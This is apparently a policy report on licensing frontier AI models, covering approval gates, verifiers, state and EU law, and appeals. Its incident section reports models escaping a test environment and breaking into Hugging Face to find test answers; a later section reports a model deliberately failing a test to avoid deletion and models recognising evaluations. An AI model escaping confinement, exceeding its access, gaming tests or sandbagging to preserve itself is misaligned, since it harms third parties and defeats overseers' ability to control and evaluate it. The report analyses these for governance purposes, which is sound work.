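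| Point in the project | What the developer submits | What the regulator can do |
|---|---|---|
| End of planning | The amount of compute it plans to use | Bring the project into the process or leave it out |
| Before training | Design, schedule, forecasts of capability, safety measures, security of its sites | Refuse permission to train |
| End of training | The finished model, the agreed list of requirements and a plan of tests | Reject the list or the plan |
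| Before release | Test results and arguments that the model meets each requirement | Ask for more evidence, refuse release or restrict it |
| After release | Incident reports and repeated tests | Inspect, fine, suspend or revoke |

The first gate only determines which projects enter the process. Any run that will use more than 10²⁶ operations, including fine-tuning, must enter, and the regulator can also include a slightly smaller run or one with an unusual design. A board of the regulator's officials and independent machine learning experts normally makes the decisions at later gates.

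Before training, the developer has to forecast a range for each of the model's scores on standard tests at several checkpoints (saved copies of the unfinished model) and explain its reasoning. The forecasts determine how much security and testing the project needs, with a margin in case the model turns out more capable than expected. If the board can't verify the reasoning, it will probably refuse permission to train.

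The developer then tests each checkpoint. If a score falls outside its forecast range, the developer must revise the later forecasts and may have to tighten security. The board can halt the run, for example if the model matches the best existing ones after only a third of its training. Developers therefore have a reason to forecast honestly, because a high forecast brings expensive precautions and a low one risks a pause. But the risk of a pause may not be enough to deter low forecasts. If each chip costs $2 an hour, halting the 20,000-chip run in the earlier example would cost about $1 million a day, and a developer might risk that to avoid months of work on security. A developer could also give ranges so wide that no score falls outside them.

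While training continues, the regulator leads the drafting of requirements for release, and the developer plans tests to show that the model meets them. In aviation, such requirements are very exact. For example, a two-engine airliner must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% once it has reached 400 feet after take-off. The FAA adds special conditions for unusual features, and the Airbus A380 had 32 special conditions. An AI regulator might add one if the checkpoints showed that a model could use the internet by itself.

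For most dangers of AI, nobody yet knows how to write an equivalent of the 1.2% rule. *Certified Safe* rates both compiling a complete list of such rules and showing that a model meets them as problems that need much more work. Until researchers solve these problems, release decisions will depend more on judgement than the comparison with aircraft suggests.

To decide whether to approve deployment, the regulator gets full access to the model and repeats some of the developer's tests, ideally without revealing which. If the model fails a requirement, the developer can change it and repeat many of the tests, or apply to deploy it in a more restricted setting. The approval lists the permitted settings, and any other use is unlawful. Use by the developer's own staff counts as one of these settings, but the scheme has no separate approval step for it.

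### ControlAI's three licences

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes three licences instead of approval at successive stages. A developer needs a training licence to train a model using more than 10²⁵ operations, and must submit plans for managing the risks of development and deployment, including a way to shut the model down. A data centre or cloud company needs a compute licence to run more than 10¹⁷ operations a second, and must track its hardware and check who its customers are. Anyone who builds an application on a licensed model needs an application licence, and must declare the application's purpose and sector.

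The compute licence starts at a low level. At the speed per chip in the earlier example, 250 chips reach the limit of 10¹⁷ operations a second, and they would need more than three years to reach the training threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The low limit makes it harder to hide a large run by splitting it up, because a developer would need about 13 data centres just below the limit to complete 10²⁵ operations in 90 days without using a licensed one. However, a university with 250 such chips would need a licence even if it never trained a frontier model.

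There would be far more application licences, so ControlAI proposes automatic approval for any application that is substantially similar to a licensed one and adds no significant capability. Such an application might still need approval from the regulator for its sector. The insurer's letter-writing model would probably qualify. But approval isn't automatic if an official has to judge whether two applications are similar, and letting the applicant decide would reduce the licence to a notification. A workable compromise would be to approve similar applications as soon as they arrive and have officials check some of them afterwards.

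A larger gap lies between the training licence, which the developer gets before the model exists, and the application licence, which concerns what people build with the model. None of the three licences clearly requires anyone to test the finished model before the developer's staff use it. ControlAI relies instead on monitoring throughout development and on bans, including one on models that escape their designated environment. Such a ban would let the authority act after an escape, but it wouldn't set a time for inspecting the model.

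### The July 2026 incident

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped in this way, and requiring approval at release would not have stopped them. OpenAI was testing how well two models could find and exploit security flaws, and had turned off some safeguards to see their full ability. The test environment was meant to keep them off the internet, but from 8 July they got around its controls through a flaw in the software that supplied their code packages. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems in search of answers to the test. They ran their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems.

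OpenAI (2026) described the more capable of the two models as a research prototype that it had never intended to release, so no release gate would have applied to the model. The break-in also happened during the kind of test that developers run to gather evidence for such a gate.

Even requiring approval before staff use would have come too late. In its technical report, OpenAI traces the earliest warning to 8 May, when an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) tried to reach the internet during a training run. Agents had succeeded by 26 May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm during a security test, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of the package software, and it took the software offline. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again a day later. OpenAI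 did not detect the suspicious activity until 19 July.

An approval before training could have covered the test environment, which existed before the prototype did. Inspectors might still have passed it, because the flaws were new. It would probably have helped more to require an outside reviewer's agreement before OpenAI could resume after any escape. The reviewer would have seen the case in late May and again on 5 July, before the break-in at Hugging Face, provided that OpenAI's staff had recognised the warnings and reported them. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Anthropic and Meta both said afterwards that their models had also hacked real systems in tests before release.

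### OpenAI's own gates

OpenAI's earlier rules, set out in its *Preparedness Framework*, applied mainly to release. The company would not deploy a model with dangerous capabilities rated "High" until it had sufficiently reduced the risks, and it required safeguards during development only if a model reached the next level, "Critical".

OpenAI tightened its control of training after the incident. In August it paused reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for finishing tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller runs to gather evidence about the models' behaviour and the safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have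 to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of this kind. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that those guidelines did not cover use by staff or release.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by OpenAI's employees, and another before release. During research, the model works in isolated environments and trains without live internet access. Staff use needs its own review because employees can give the model access to the wider internet, code and internal systems, as ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* explains. The company then has to rely less on isolation and more on monitoring and the model's own behaviour.

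Software enforces some of these rules. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a central service, Control Room, that checks whether a research job still has permission each time the job requests output from a model. Every research job that runs agents must have an approved safety case. If Control Room fails, no job gets any output.

OpenAI's tighter August controls did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, a research model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. The November rules were not yet in place.

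OpenAI, a leading developer, already works with staged gates, although it says they slow its releases. This weakens the objection that such gates are impractical. It is less useful as evidence of how a licensing system would perform, because OpenAI sets the requirements, judges the evidence and can change the rules when they become inconvenient.

### Judging a model that does not exist yet

Opponents of requiring approval before training argue that the authority can't know what it would be approving. Developers can estimate fairly well how accurately a larger model will predict text, but particular abilities may appear suddenly, as *Certified Safe* concedes. An authority that has to guess may refuse a harmless model or approve a dangerous one, and a refusal may set a developer back a year. These opponents think the authority should wait until it can test the finished model.

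The objection is right about forecasts, but an authority can examine a lot before training without them. It can inspect a data centre's defences against theft, have experts try to break out of the test environment, and check that the developer can stop a run quickly. If it doesn't know how capable the model will be, it can require protection suited to the most capable plausible result. The extra protection is wasteful if the model is weak, though the developer can reuse the facilities for its next run.

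The authority could also require approval midway through training, after the first phase, in which the model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning can then turn the model into an agent that uses tools, and OpenAI's agents first tried to escape during training. Approval between the two phases would be based on tests of a real model and would come before the model had much chance to act. However, the developer would already have paid for the first phase.

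### Money already spent

The US Supreme Court considered a similar problem in 1961, after the Atomic Energy Commission had allowed a company to start building the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit and postponed the final decision on safety until the operating licence stage. The Court upheld the permit. Justice William Douglas dissented, warning that once a company had invested millions, the momentum would be on its side, because no agency wants to be responsible for a white elephant. Fermi 1 received its operating licence, and in 1966 part of its fuel melted, though without a significant release of radiation.

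Some of this pressure is rational. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train, and releasing it would bring $1.5 billion in benefits and $1 billion in expected harm. Before training, the cost and expected harm together exceed the benefits by $500 million, so the authority should refuse the project. After training, the developer can't recover its $1 billion, and the benefits exceed the expected harm by $500 million, so the authority should approve the release, even though the evidence of danger hasn't changed. A developer that expects this reasoning has an incentive to spend as much as possible before anyone examines the danger.

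The Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island shows what can happen when requirements change between approvals. Its owner received a construction permit in 1973 and later needed a separate operating licence. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, federal rules required detailed emergency plans for the area around a plant. In 1983 Suffolk County concluded that it could not evacuate residents safely and refused to take part in an emergency plan, and New York State supported the county. The plant cost more than $5 billion, compared with an early estimate of under $100 million.

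The federal regulator, by then the NRC, allowed the finished plant to run tests at low power in 1985. In 1987 it changed its rules so that it could approve a company's emergency plan even if local governments would not cooperate, and in April 1989 it granted Shoreham a full-power licence. The owner had already agreed with the state to close the plant, and it never operated commercially. The 1987 change fits Douglas's warning, although the NRC also had a reason not to let local governments veto a federal licence by refusing to plan.

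In 1989 the NRC introduced a combined licence, which covers construction and operation. The NRC settles the design, the site and the emergency plans before construction, and lists the inspections and tests that the finished plant must pass. It must still confirm the results before the operator loads fuel, but opponents can't easily reopen settled questions. Two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia received combined licences in 2012, and the NRC cleared the first to load fuel ten years later.

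A combined licence suits a design that is finished before construction. In AI, it could work for a new version of an approved model trained by the same methods. With a new kind of model, the authority would have to set all the tests before anyone knew what to test for. It would do better to set minimum requirements before training and add to them only if training or an accident elsewhere revealed a new danger. *Certified Safe* instead has the regulator and the developer agree on the requirements during training, when the developer has already spent much of its budget and can press for easier terms.

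AI developers have more options than Shoreham's owner had. If an authority refuses public release, the developer can retrain the model, offer it to fewer customers or use what it learned in its next project. But a model loses value faster than a reactor because competitors soon match it, so even a short delay at the final approval stage can put pressure on the authority to allow release.

### Safety cases

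Reviewers could consider a safety case before training, before staff use and before release. Aguirre's scheme requires this kind of argument for its higher tiers. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties each one to deployment in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to decisions about developing a model as well as deploying it. The context matters because an argument that relies on trusted employees and close monitoring does not show that public release would be safe.

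A safety case usually has the form of a tree. At the top is the main claim, for example that employees can safely let a model work on the company's code. Below it are the claims that would make it true, and each of those rests on evidence such as test results or inspections. Suppose the case makes three claims:

- The model attempts something harmful in 1 task out of 10,000.
- The limits on its access fail to stop 10% of those attempts.
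- The monitoring system misses 5% of them.

If the failures are independent, a harmful action gets through undetected in 1 task out of 2 million. At 100,000 tasks a day, that happens about once every 20 days.

The assumption of independence may be wrong, as it was for two reviewers who share the same information. A model that can get around the access limits may also be good at avoiding the monitors. If the monitors miss half of the attempts that get past the limits, a harmful action gets through every two days, ten times as often as estimated, even if all three original figures are correct. A reviewer therefore has to examine whether the claims together support the conclusion, as METR did when it agreed with Anthropic's low risk rating but not with the reasons for it.

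Anthropic wrote in 2024 that a full safety case could run to hundreds of pages and should ideally end with an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. Nobody has shown that such a number would be reliable. OpenAI says it is working towards safety cases but doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. Safety cases are still useful because they require developers to state their assumptions, which reviewers can then challenge.

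### How far tests can be trusted

Tests before release easily miss rare failures. If a model does something dangerous in 1 task out of 10,000, a set of 1,000 tests has a 90% chance of missing it. It takes about 30,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. Staff use can supply that many real tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that earlier tests had missed, which led the company to pause access. This is a good reason to require a period of limited staff use before release, but that period needs its own approval because the failures can do harm.

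Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends. This doesn't show that the model changed its behaviour as a result. The tests might even be representative if it had the same suspicion during real work, but an authority can't assume that or determine it from the test results alone.

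Counting only the cases where a model states that it is being tested can underestimate how often it recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time in tests by the UK institute, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. It also describes a model that worked out the correct answers to a test but deliberately submitted a failing score to avoid deletion. A developer that relied on that score would underestimate what the model could do.

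In a study described in OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that often reasoned about how they were being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so such tests can help a developer choose the better of two models. A licensing authority has the harder task of deciding whether one model is safe enough, and for that it needs to know how often the model will fail outside the tests.

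In its September guidelines, OpenAI recommends tracking how often models recognise tests and blocking further work if they do so too often. A strict limit might block every frontier model, given the UK institute's figure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that control should depend less on tests before release and more on gradual deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. This is convincing for models that a developer can withdraw, but the tests before release are the last chance to refuse approval for a model whose weights anyone can download.

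### What each gate could rest on

| Gate | Most useful evidence | What the authority still won't know |
|---|---|---|
| Before a large training run | Security inspections, attempts to break out of the test environment, results from smaller models | What the model will be able to do |
| Before reinforcement learning | Tests of the partly trained model, a trial of the system for stopping a run | How the model will act as an agent |
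| Before staff use | Capability tests, logs from training, a safety case for the proposed access | How it will behave over long tasks with real data |
| Before public release | The record of staff use, a limited release, outside attempts to defeat the safeguards | What millions of users will try |
| Before release of the weights | Tests after experts have removed the safeguards by fine-tuning | What later methods will make possible |

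Requiring full approval at every point would block many safe projects. If 10% of safe projects were wrongly refused at each gate and the errors were independent, four gates would stop 34% of them. At the gate before reinforcement learning, the developer could therefore report its test results instead of seeking full approval, and continue unless a result exceeds a limit set in the training approval. The insurer's adaptation needs none of the early gates, because it involves no large training run and the underlying model has already passed them.

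Staff use needs a different kind of approval because developers produce new internal versions so often that an authority reviewing each one would always be behind. The authority could instead approve a level of access, such as work on the company's code without an internet connection, for every version that stays within tested limits on capability. The developer would need permission again to widen the access, to use a version that exceeded those limits, or to resume use after an escape.

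## Who could decide at each level for frontier AI?

A central authority can't check that each internal version of every company's models stays within the limits of its approval, so a local body has to do it. This could be the company's own review board, a licensed private verifier, a US state, or a national regulator that works under an international body.

| Local body | Expertise | Independence | Access to secrets | Harm that crosses borders |
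|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company review board | Best on its own models | Weakest | All company secrets, few classified ones | Little reason to count it |
| Licensed verifier | Good, but few people have the skills | Depends on who chooses and pays it | Whatever the law or a contract grants | Can work in many countries, but can't stop a foreign company |
| US state | Must hire or borrow most of it | Good, though states want the industry's jobs | Company records if state law requires them, rarely classified ones | Powers mostly end at the state line |
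| National regulator under an international body | High in a few countries | Good, though it may favour national companies | Best, including intelligence | Best, if other countries take part |

### The company's own review board

A board inside the company can see the training logs and talk to the engineers on the day something goes wrong. Whether that helps depends on the board's powers. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) ask every laboratory to name the person who can stop a training run or a release, not just recommend stopping it. Their model is a rocket launch, where a single "no-go" from any station holds the countdown. They also want someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the project going ahead to challenge decisions before they are made, and the company to publish how many decisions changed after a challenge. Boeing's unit failed to meet the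 conditions about both pay and pressure.

Even a board that met them all would belong to a company that earns the profits from a release and bears only part of the harm. It therefore makes sense to let such a board stop a project, but to send any project it approves to an outside reviewer.

A developer also knows less about how customers use its model than about the model itself. In *Final Authority in AI Governance*, Wang (2026) accepts strong controls on frontier capabilities at the developer's end, but argues that the hospital or bank using an AI system should have final authority over what it does there. This division is reasonable for the insurer's letters, but it doesn't help with a model that could design a pathogen, because the customer would bear hardly any of the harm.

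### A licensed private verifier

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, gives the most detailed account of how private verifiers could work. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, which promotes independent verification. The scheme has six steps:

1. A legislature creates a commission of officials and outside experts. The commission licenses private verifiers that have shown technical competence and independence from the industry.
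2. Each verifier publishes its own standards for safety and security.
3. A developer that wants certification chooses a verifier. Nobody has to take part.
4. The verifier certifies the developer if it meets the standards, and audits it every year.
5. In exchange, people harmed by someone else's misuse of the developer's models can't sue the developer in tort, the branch of law that covers compensation for injury and loss.
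6. The commission audits the verifiers periodically and decides whether to renew their licences.

The protection in step 5 is a "safe harbour". If a fraudster used a certified developer's model to empty people's bank accounts, the victims could sue the fraudster but not the developer. They could still sue the developer if the model escaped during a test and committed the fraud itself, so the safe harbour would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in. The safe harbour also leaves other laws in place, such as civil rights and consumer protection laws. Ball suggests legislators could limit it to smaller incidents, for example those with under $500 million in property damage. They could also replace it with a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which a victim could try to rebut.

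A developer loses the safe harbour if its verifier withdraws certification because the developer broke the standards. It also gets no protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. A verifier loses its licence if the commission finds it negligent, for instance for ignoring a client's violations. All its clients then lose their protection.

In this scheme the verifier needs a licence but the developer doesn't. To use verifiers as the local level of a licensing system, a country would have to make certification compulsory. It could then offer a smaller safe harbour or none.

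### Would verifiers compete on leniency?

Developers that choose and pay their verifiers may prefer lenient ones. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, point to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another. Investors relied on ratings that didn't reflect the risk.

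Ball replies that a verifier's clients share the penalty for its failures. Suppose companies A and B both pick the most lenient verifier, and B's badly supervised model causes a disaster. The commission revokes the verifier's licence, and both companies lose their protection. Each company therefore has a reason to avoid a verifier with careless clients.

How well this works depends on how likely the commission is to revoke a lenient verifier's licence. Suppose such a verifier saves a developer $20 million a year in testing and delay, but is one percentage point more likely each year to lose its licence. The developer still gains from leniency unless losing the safe harbour would cost it more than $2 billion. If better audits raised the difference to ten points, a loss of more than $200 million would deter it. The commission may also hesitate to revoke a licence because doing so would punish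 careful clients for someone else's negligence, especially if there are only two or three verifiers. A company can't pay out more than it owns, so the threat of lawsuits is weakest for the largest catastrophes.

Kalkar and colleagues would instead take the choice of verifier away from developers. Companies would pay compulsory fees into a common fund, and a separate administrator would assign and pay the verifiers, much as the researchers in Gujarat did with pollution auditors. This would remove most of the verifiers' reason to be lenient, but also some of the competition that Ball hopes will produce better methods. The administrator could restore some of that competition by giving more work to verifiers that find more planted flaws.

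A fund wouldn't create more experts, though. Kalkar and colleagues note that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of frontier companies, and that the two groups often share ideas about the risks. Verifiers could miss the same dangers as the developers, even without a financial conflict of interest.

They also propose a procedure for giving verifiers access to company secrets. The verifier lists the evidence it needs before testing starts, an oversight body decides whether the request is proportionate, and an arbitrator settles disputes. If the company still withholds something, the verifier can report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. A licensing authority should treat that result as a refusal, or at least as a reason to take over the case, since companies could otherwise benefit from withholding evidence.

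California has adopted a much weaker version of the verifier model. Under SB 813, which the governor signed in September 2026, a state agency must have rules for designating verifiers by 2028. According to the bill text on GovBuddy (*SB 813*, 2026), no developer has to hire a verifier, and courts may treat an audit as relevant to a lawsuit but not as conclusive. Verifiers may take money from the companies they assess, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result, but a company that dislikes a result can still hire a different verifier the next year. Connecticut has approved a pilot with up to five verifiers.

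### What California, New York and Illinois require

These three states have laws aimed specifically at frontier developers, and none of them licenses models.

| State law | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Register; publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
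| Illinois SB 315 | Undergo an independent audit of catastrophic risks every year | Audits from 2028 |

California and New York place their fullest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. In California, New York and Illinois, a developer that has met its duties can release a model without an official's approval. The Illinois audit comes closest to an outside check. Auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developer, according to Kalkar and colleagues, but the law doesn't name a body to designate them.

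The laws still produce information that a licensing authority would need, especially incident reports. California can also draw on more expertise than most states, since several leading developers are headquartered there. But a state agency has no automatic access to the National Security Agency's classified tests, and most of the people at risk from a catastrophe live outside the state.

### The argument over federal pre-emption

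Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law, and the Trump administration wants Congress to pre-empt state regulation of AI development. In March 2026 the White House said states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", though they could keep general laws against fraud and decide where data centres go, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). The White House's main argument is that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies down.

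The administration has also tried to act without Congress. An executive order of December 2025 created a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and it cut off some broadband funding for states whose laws the administration considered onerous. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules already override conflicting state laws like Colorado's. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that neither the President nor an agency can erase a state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But pressure can work without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its AI law with a milder one in May, before any judge had decided the lawsuits that the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had brought against it.

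At a debate in December, Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association said that differing definitions and requirements burden small firms most, and that some might leave a state. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, replied that states had stepped in because Congress had not acted. He criticised a proposed three-year limit on state rules, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Although Fiefia opposes broad pre-emption, he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, as Oates's guideline would.

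The harder disagreement is over what states may do while the federal rules are weak. On 19 November Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, called for replacing the bill's limits on state law with "floor preemption", which would let stricter state laws survive. NIH's biosafety rules already set a minimum in this way, while the NRC's standards can limit how strict state requirements are.

Until a federal authority can refuse a dangerous model, a federal floor that lets states add stricter rules is better than a ceiling that stops them. A floor means some duplicated paperwork for companies, but a ceiling could leave nobody with the power to respond to a new risk. Once a federal authority can refuse dangerous models, the case for a single decision on each frontier model becomes much stronger, because fifty states with separate vetoes would block many safe models even if each state made few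 mistakes.

### How the European Union divides the work

The EU's AI Act splits supervision between the European Commission's AI Office and authorities in each member state. The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models. National authorities supervise most AI systems, meaning the products people build with those models.

An amendment in July 2026, Regulation 2026/1744, moved more supervision to the EU's AI Office. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that the AI Office is now solely responsible for an AI system if the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. These powers took effect on 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert.

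If a French developer offers a chatbot that runs on its own model, the AI Office supervises both. If a Dutch insurer builds a chatbot on that model, the Dutch authorities supervise the chatbot and the AI Office supervises the model. The exceptions are products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices, and certain systems in policing, border control, finance and the courts. National authorities supervise those, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

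Corporate ownership is an odd basis for choosing a supervisor. If the model's developer bought the insurer's software business, the insurer's chatbot would get a new supervisor without becoming any more dangerous. But when one company makes both the model and the product, having one supervisor for both keeps the evidence in one place, so the supervisor can trace a failure from the product back to the training.

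A developer doesn't need a licence from the AI Office to release a model, but it must notify the Commission when the model crosses the threshold for systemic risk, then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand information, test the model, impose fines and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the AI Office to a dangerous model that doesn't meet any threshold, which gives outsiders a way to prompt a call-in. The European Parliament's summary of the amendment stresses that the Commission must provide enough staff for this work.

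### Certifying countries instead of companies

A national regulator can't protect its own public from a model trained carelessly abroad and offered online. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries that had adopted minimum standards and could enforce them. Each country's own regulator would license companies.

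The standards could require each country to issue three kinds of licence:

- one for developing and deploying a frontier model, with an example threshold of 10²⁴ operations;
- one for the company that trains it, which would depend on its security and its record of compliance;
- one for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, which could not serve unlicensed developers or projects.

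At the speed per chip used earlier, 1,000 chips would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 29 days, so the data-centre licence would cover most sites that could train such a model quickly. A threshold of 10²⁴ operations is now very low for a frontier model, and Trager and colleagues expected regulators to adjust it.

Trade rules would enforce certification. A country that let its companies train large models without a licence would fail certification. Certified countries would then refuse to import its AI products and other goods made using its AI, and would stop selling it advanced chips. Each country might have to write these restrictions into its law to keep its own certification. The penalties would then apply by default unless governments acted together to prevent them. Aviation works partly this way. The FAA checks whether other countries meet international safety standards, and can bar a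 country's airlines from the United States if that country doesn't meet them.

The arrangement also limits the spread of secrets, because inspectors from a rival country never need to see a company's algorithms. But whoever sets a compute threshold still has to know how efficient the best training methods are, and the country that discovered them may not want to share that. That country could recommend a threshold without giving its reasons, much as governments pass intelligence to nuclear inspectors without revealing their sources, though other countries would find the recommendation less persuasive.

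Enforcement would be hardest against the countries that matter most, because a country that makes its own chips and has a huge home market can tolerate trade restrictions. If one large market left the agreement, others might follow. It would also be difficult to show that a car or a medicine was made with the help of an unlicensed model. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. In 2025, Ball saw no path to a global system, given the rivalry between the United States and China. A smaller group of allied countries could start their own system, but it would leave out some of the developers that worry them.

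Many countries also lack the rules that an international body would certify. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that only the EU and South Korea combined a definition of general-purpose AI with a numerical trigger. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. If a country lacks a capable regulator, Trager and colleagues would let the international body monitor companies there at the government's request. The government would keep the power to punish those companies.

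### Three cases in one system

Suppose a country combines these bodies. Each developer has a review board that can stop its projects. Licensed verifiers, assigned and paid by a common fund, decide routine cases. A national authority decides the rest and audits the verifiers, and an international organisation certifies the authority. States keep their rules on how insurers, hospitals and employers use AI. Anyone planning a training run above 10²³ operations must send the authority a short notice answering a few questions about the design.

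**A minor fine-tune.** An insurer adapts an approved model with 500 billion weights, using 200 million tokens of old letters. That takes about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, one hundred-thousandth of the original training run in the earlier example. Even a little fine-tuning can remove safeguards, so the verifier repeats the tests for dangerous abilities and tries to defeat the safeguards. The model's developer must give it the earlier results for comparison. The verifier finds no change, so it approves the adaptation and records it. The national authority sees the case only if it is selected for a random check.

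A large developer plans to train a new flagship model with twenty times the compute of its last run. Its review board approves the plan, but a run this large also needs a decision from the national authority. Before the authority reviews the case, a verifier inspects the test environment and tries to break out of it, so the authority starts with evidence that the developer didn't select. The authority adds classified tests that the verifier may not see. It decides whether training may begin, what access the company's staff may have and whether the public may use the model. Between those decisions, the verifier checks each internal version against the approved limits and must report any escape at once. Other certified countries can rely on the authority's approval without inspecting the weights, although they may still restrict particular uses.

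A start-up plans a small training run for a model with an untried design that keeps learning after release. The run needs 3 × 10²³ operations, which 250 chips could finish in about 35 days. It falls below both the EU's threshold and the one Trager and colleagues suggested, and the data centre is too small to need the licence they proposed. The new design would appear only in the notice, so a start-up that described it as routine might escape attention.

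This one answers honestly, and the case goes to a verifier. The verifier has no reliable test for a model that changes after testing, which is enough under the system's rules to send the case to the national authority. The authority allows training on an isolated network, asks for results halfway through and withholds permission for release until it has worked out how often to repeat the tests. It then publishes the method so that a verifier can decide the next case of this kind. If the small model matches much larger ones, the authority also has to lower its compute thresholds.

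## How should decisions be reviewed, re-examined and reopened?

A licensing system will sometimes refuse a safe model and sometimes approve a dangerous one. The table lists five ways of correcting a decision.

| Mechanism | Who can start it | Who decides | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | The applicant, or the body itself | The people who decided the first time | Their own decision, usually to fix a clear mistake |
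| Re-examination | The applicant, or nobody if the rules make it automatic | Different reviewers, often in the same body | The assessment of the same application |
| Appeal | Usually someone the decision harms | A higher body or a court | It can annul the decision, and some bodies can replace it |
| Call-in | The central authority | The central authority | It takes the whole case from the local body |
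| Reopening | The authority, or a developer with new evidence | Normally the body that gave the approval | It can tighten, suspend or withdraw an approval, or relax its conditions |

An appeal examines whether a decision was right when the authority made it, while reopening examines whether it is still right. Reopening can therefore end an approval that was right when it was granted. Laws don't always use the words this way. China's "appeal" against an ethics committee's decision would be called a reconsideration here, because it goes back to the same committee.

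Call-in corrects only the decisions of local bodies. If the national authority wrongly approves a flagship model, no higher regulator can take over the case, so someone else has to object.

### Appeals as error correction

Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, gives an economic reason for letting the losing side decide which cases are appealed. Losers often know whether the decision was mistaken. If appealing costs something, those with good cases will tend to appeal and those with bad ones will tend not to. The higher tribunal then hears few cases, but these include many of the mistakes. This can be cheaper than making every first decision more carefully. It also explains why appeals are started by the loser rather than the tribunal, which would have to study each case to find out whether it deserved review.

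The condition for this sorting appears in Shavell (1996), in *Reply to a Comment on “The Appeals Process*. Let Rc be what an applicant can expect to gain by appealing a mistaken decision, Rn what it can expect to gain by appealing a correct one, and c the cost of the appeal. Only wronged applicants appeal if:

Rc > c > Rn

If appealing is so cheap that everyone does it, a fee can raise the cost enough to deter applicants who were not wronged, but not those who were. If appealing is so expensive that even wronged applicants give up, a subsidy can lower the cost.

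Suppose releasing a frontier model is worth $500 million to the developer, an appeal costs $5 million, and the appeals body overturns 90% of mistaken refusals and 20% of correct ones. The expected gain from appealing, before costs, is then $450 million if the refusal was mistaken (Rc) and $100 million if it was correct (Rn), so every developer appeals. A fee would have to exceed $95 million to deter developers whose refusals were correct, and a start-up with a safe model couldn't pay that. A deposit that is returned if the developer wins is fairer, because a wrongly refused developer will probably win. A $120 million deposit would be just enough to deter developers whose refusals were correct, and would cost wrongly refused ones $12 million on average. But a start-up would still have to raise the full deposit, and neither a fee nor a deposit helps if a developer sincerely believes that its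 dangerous model is safe.

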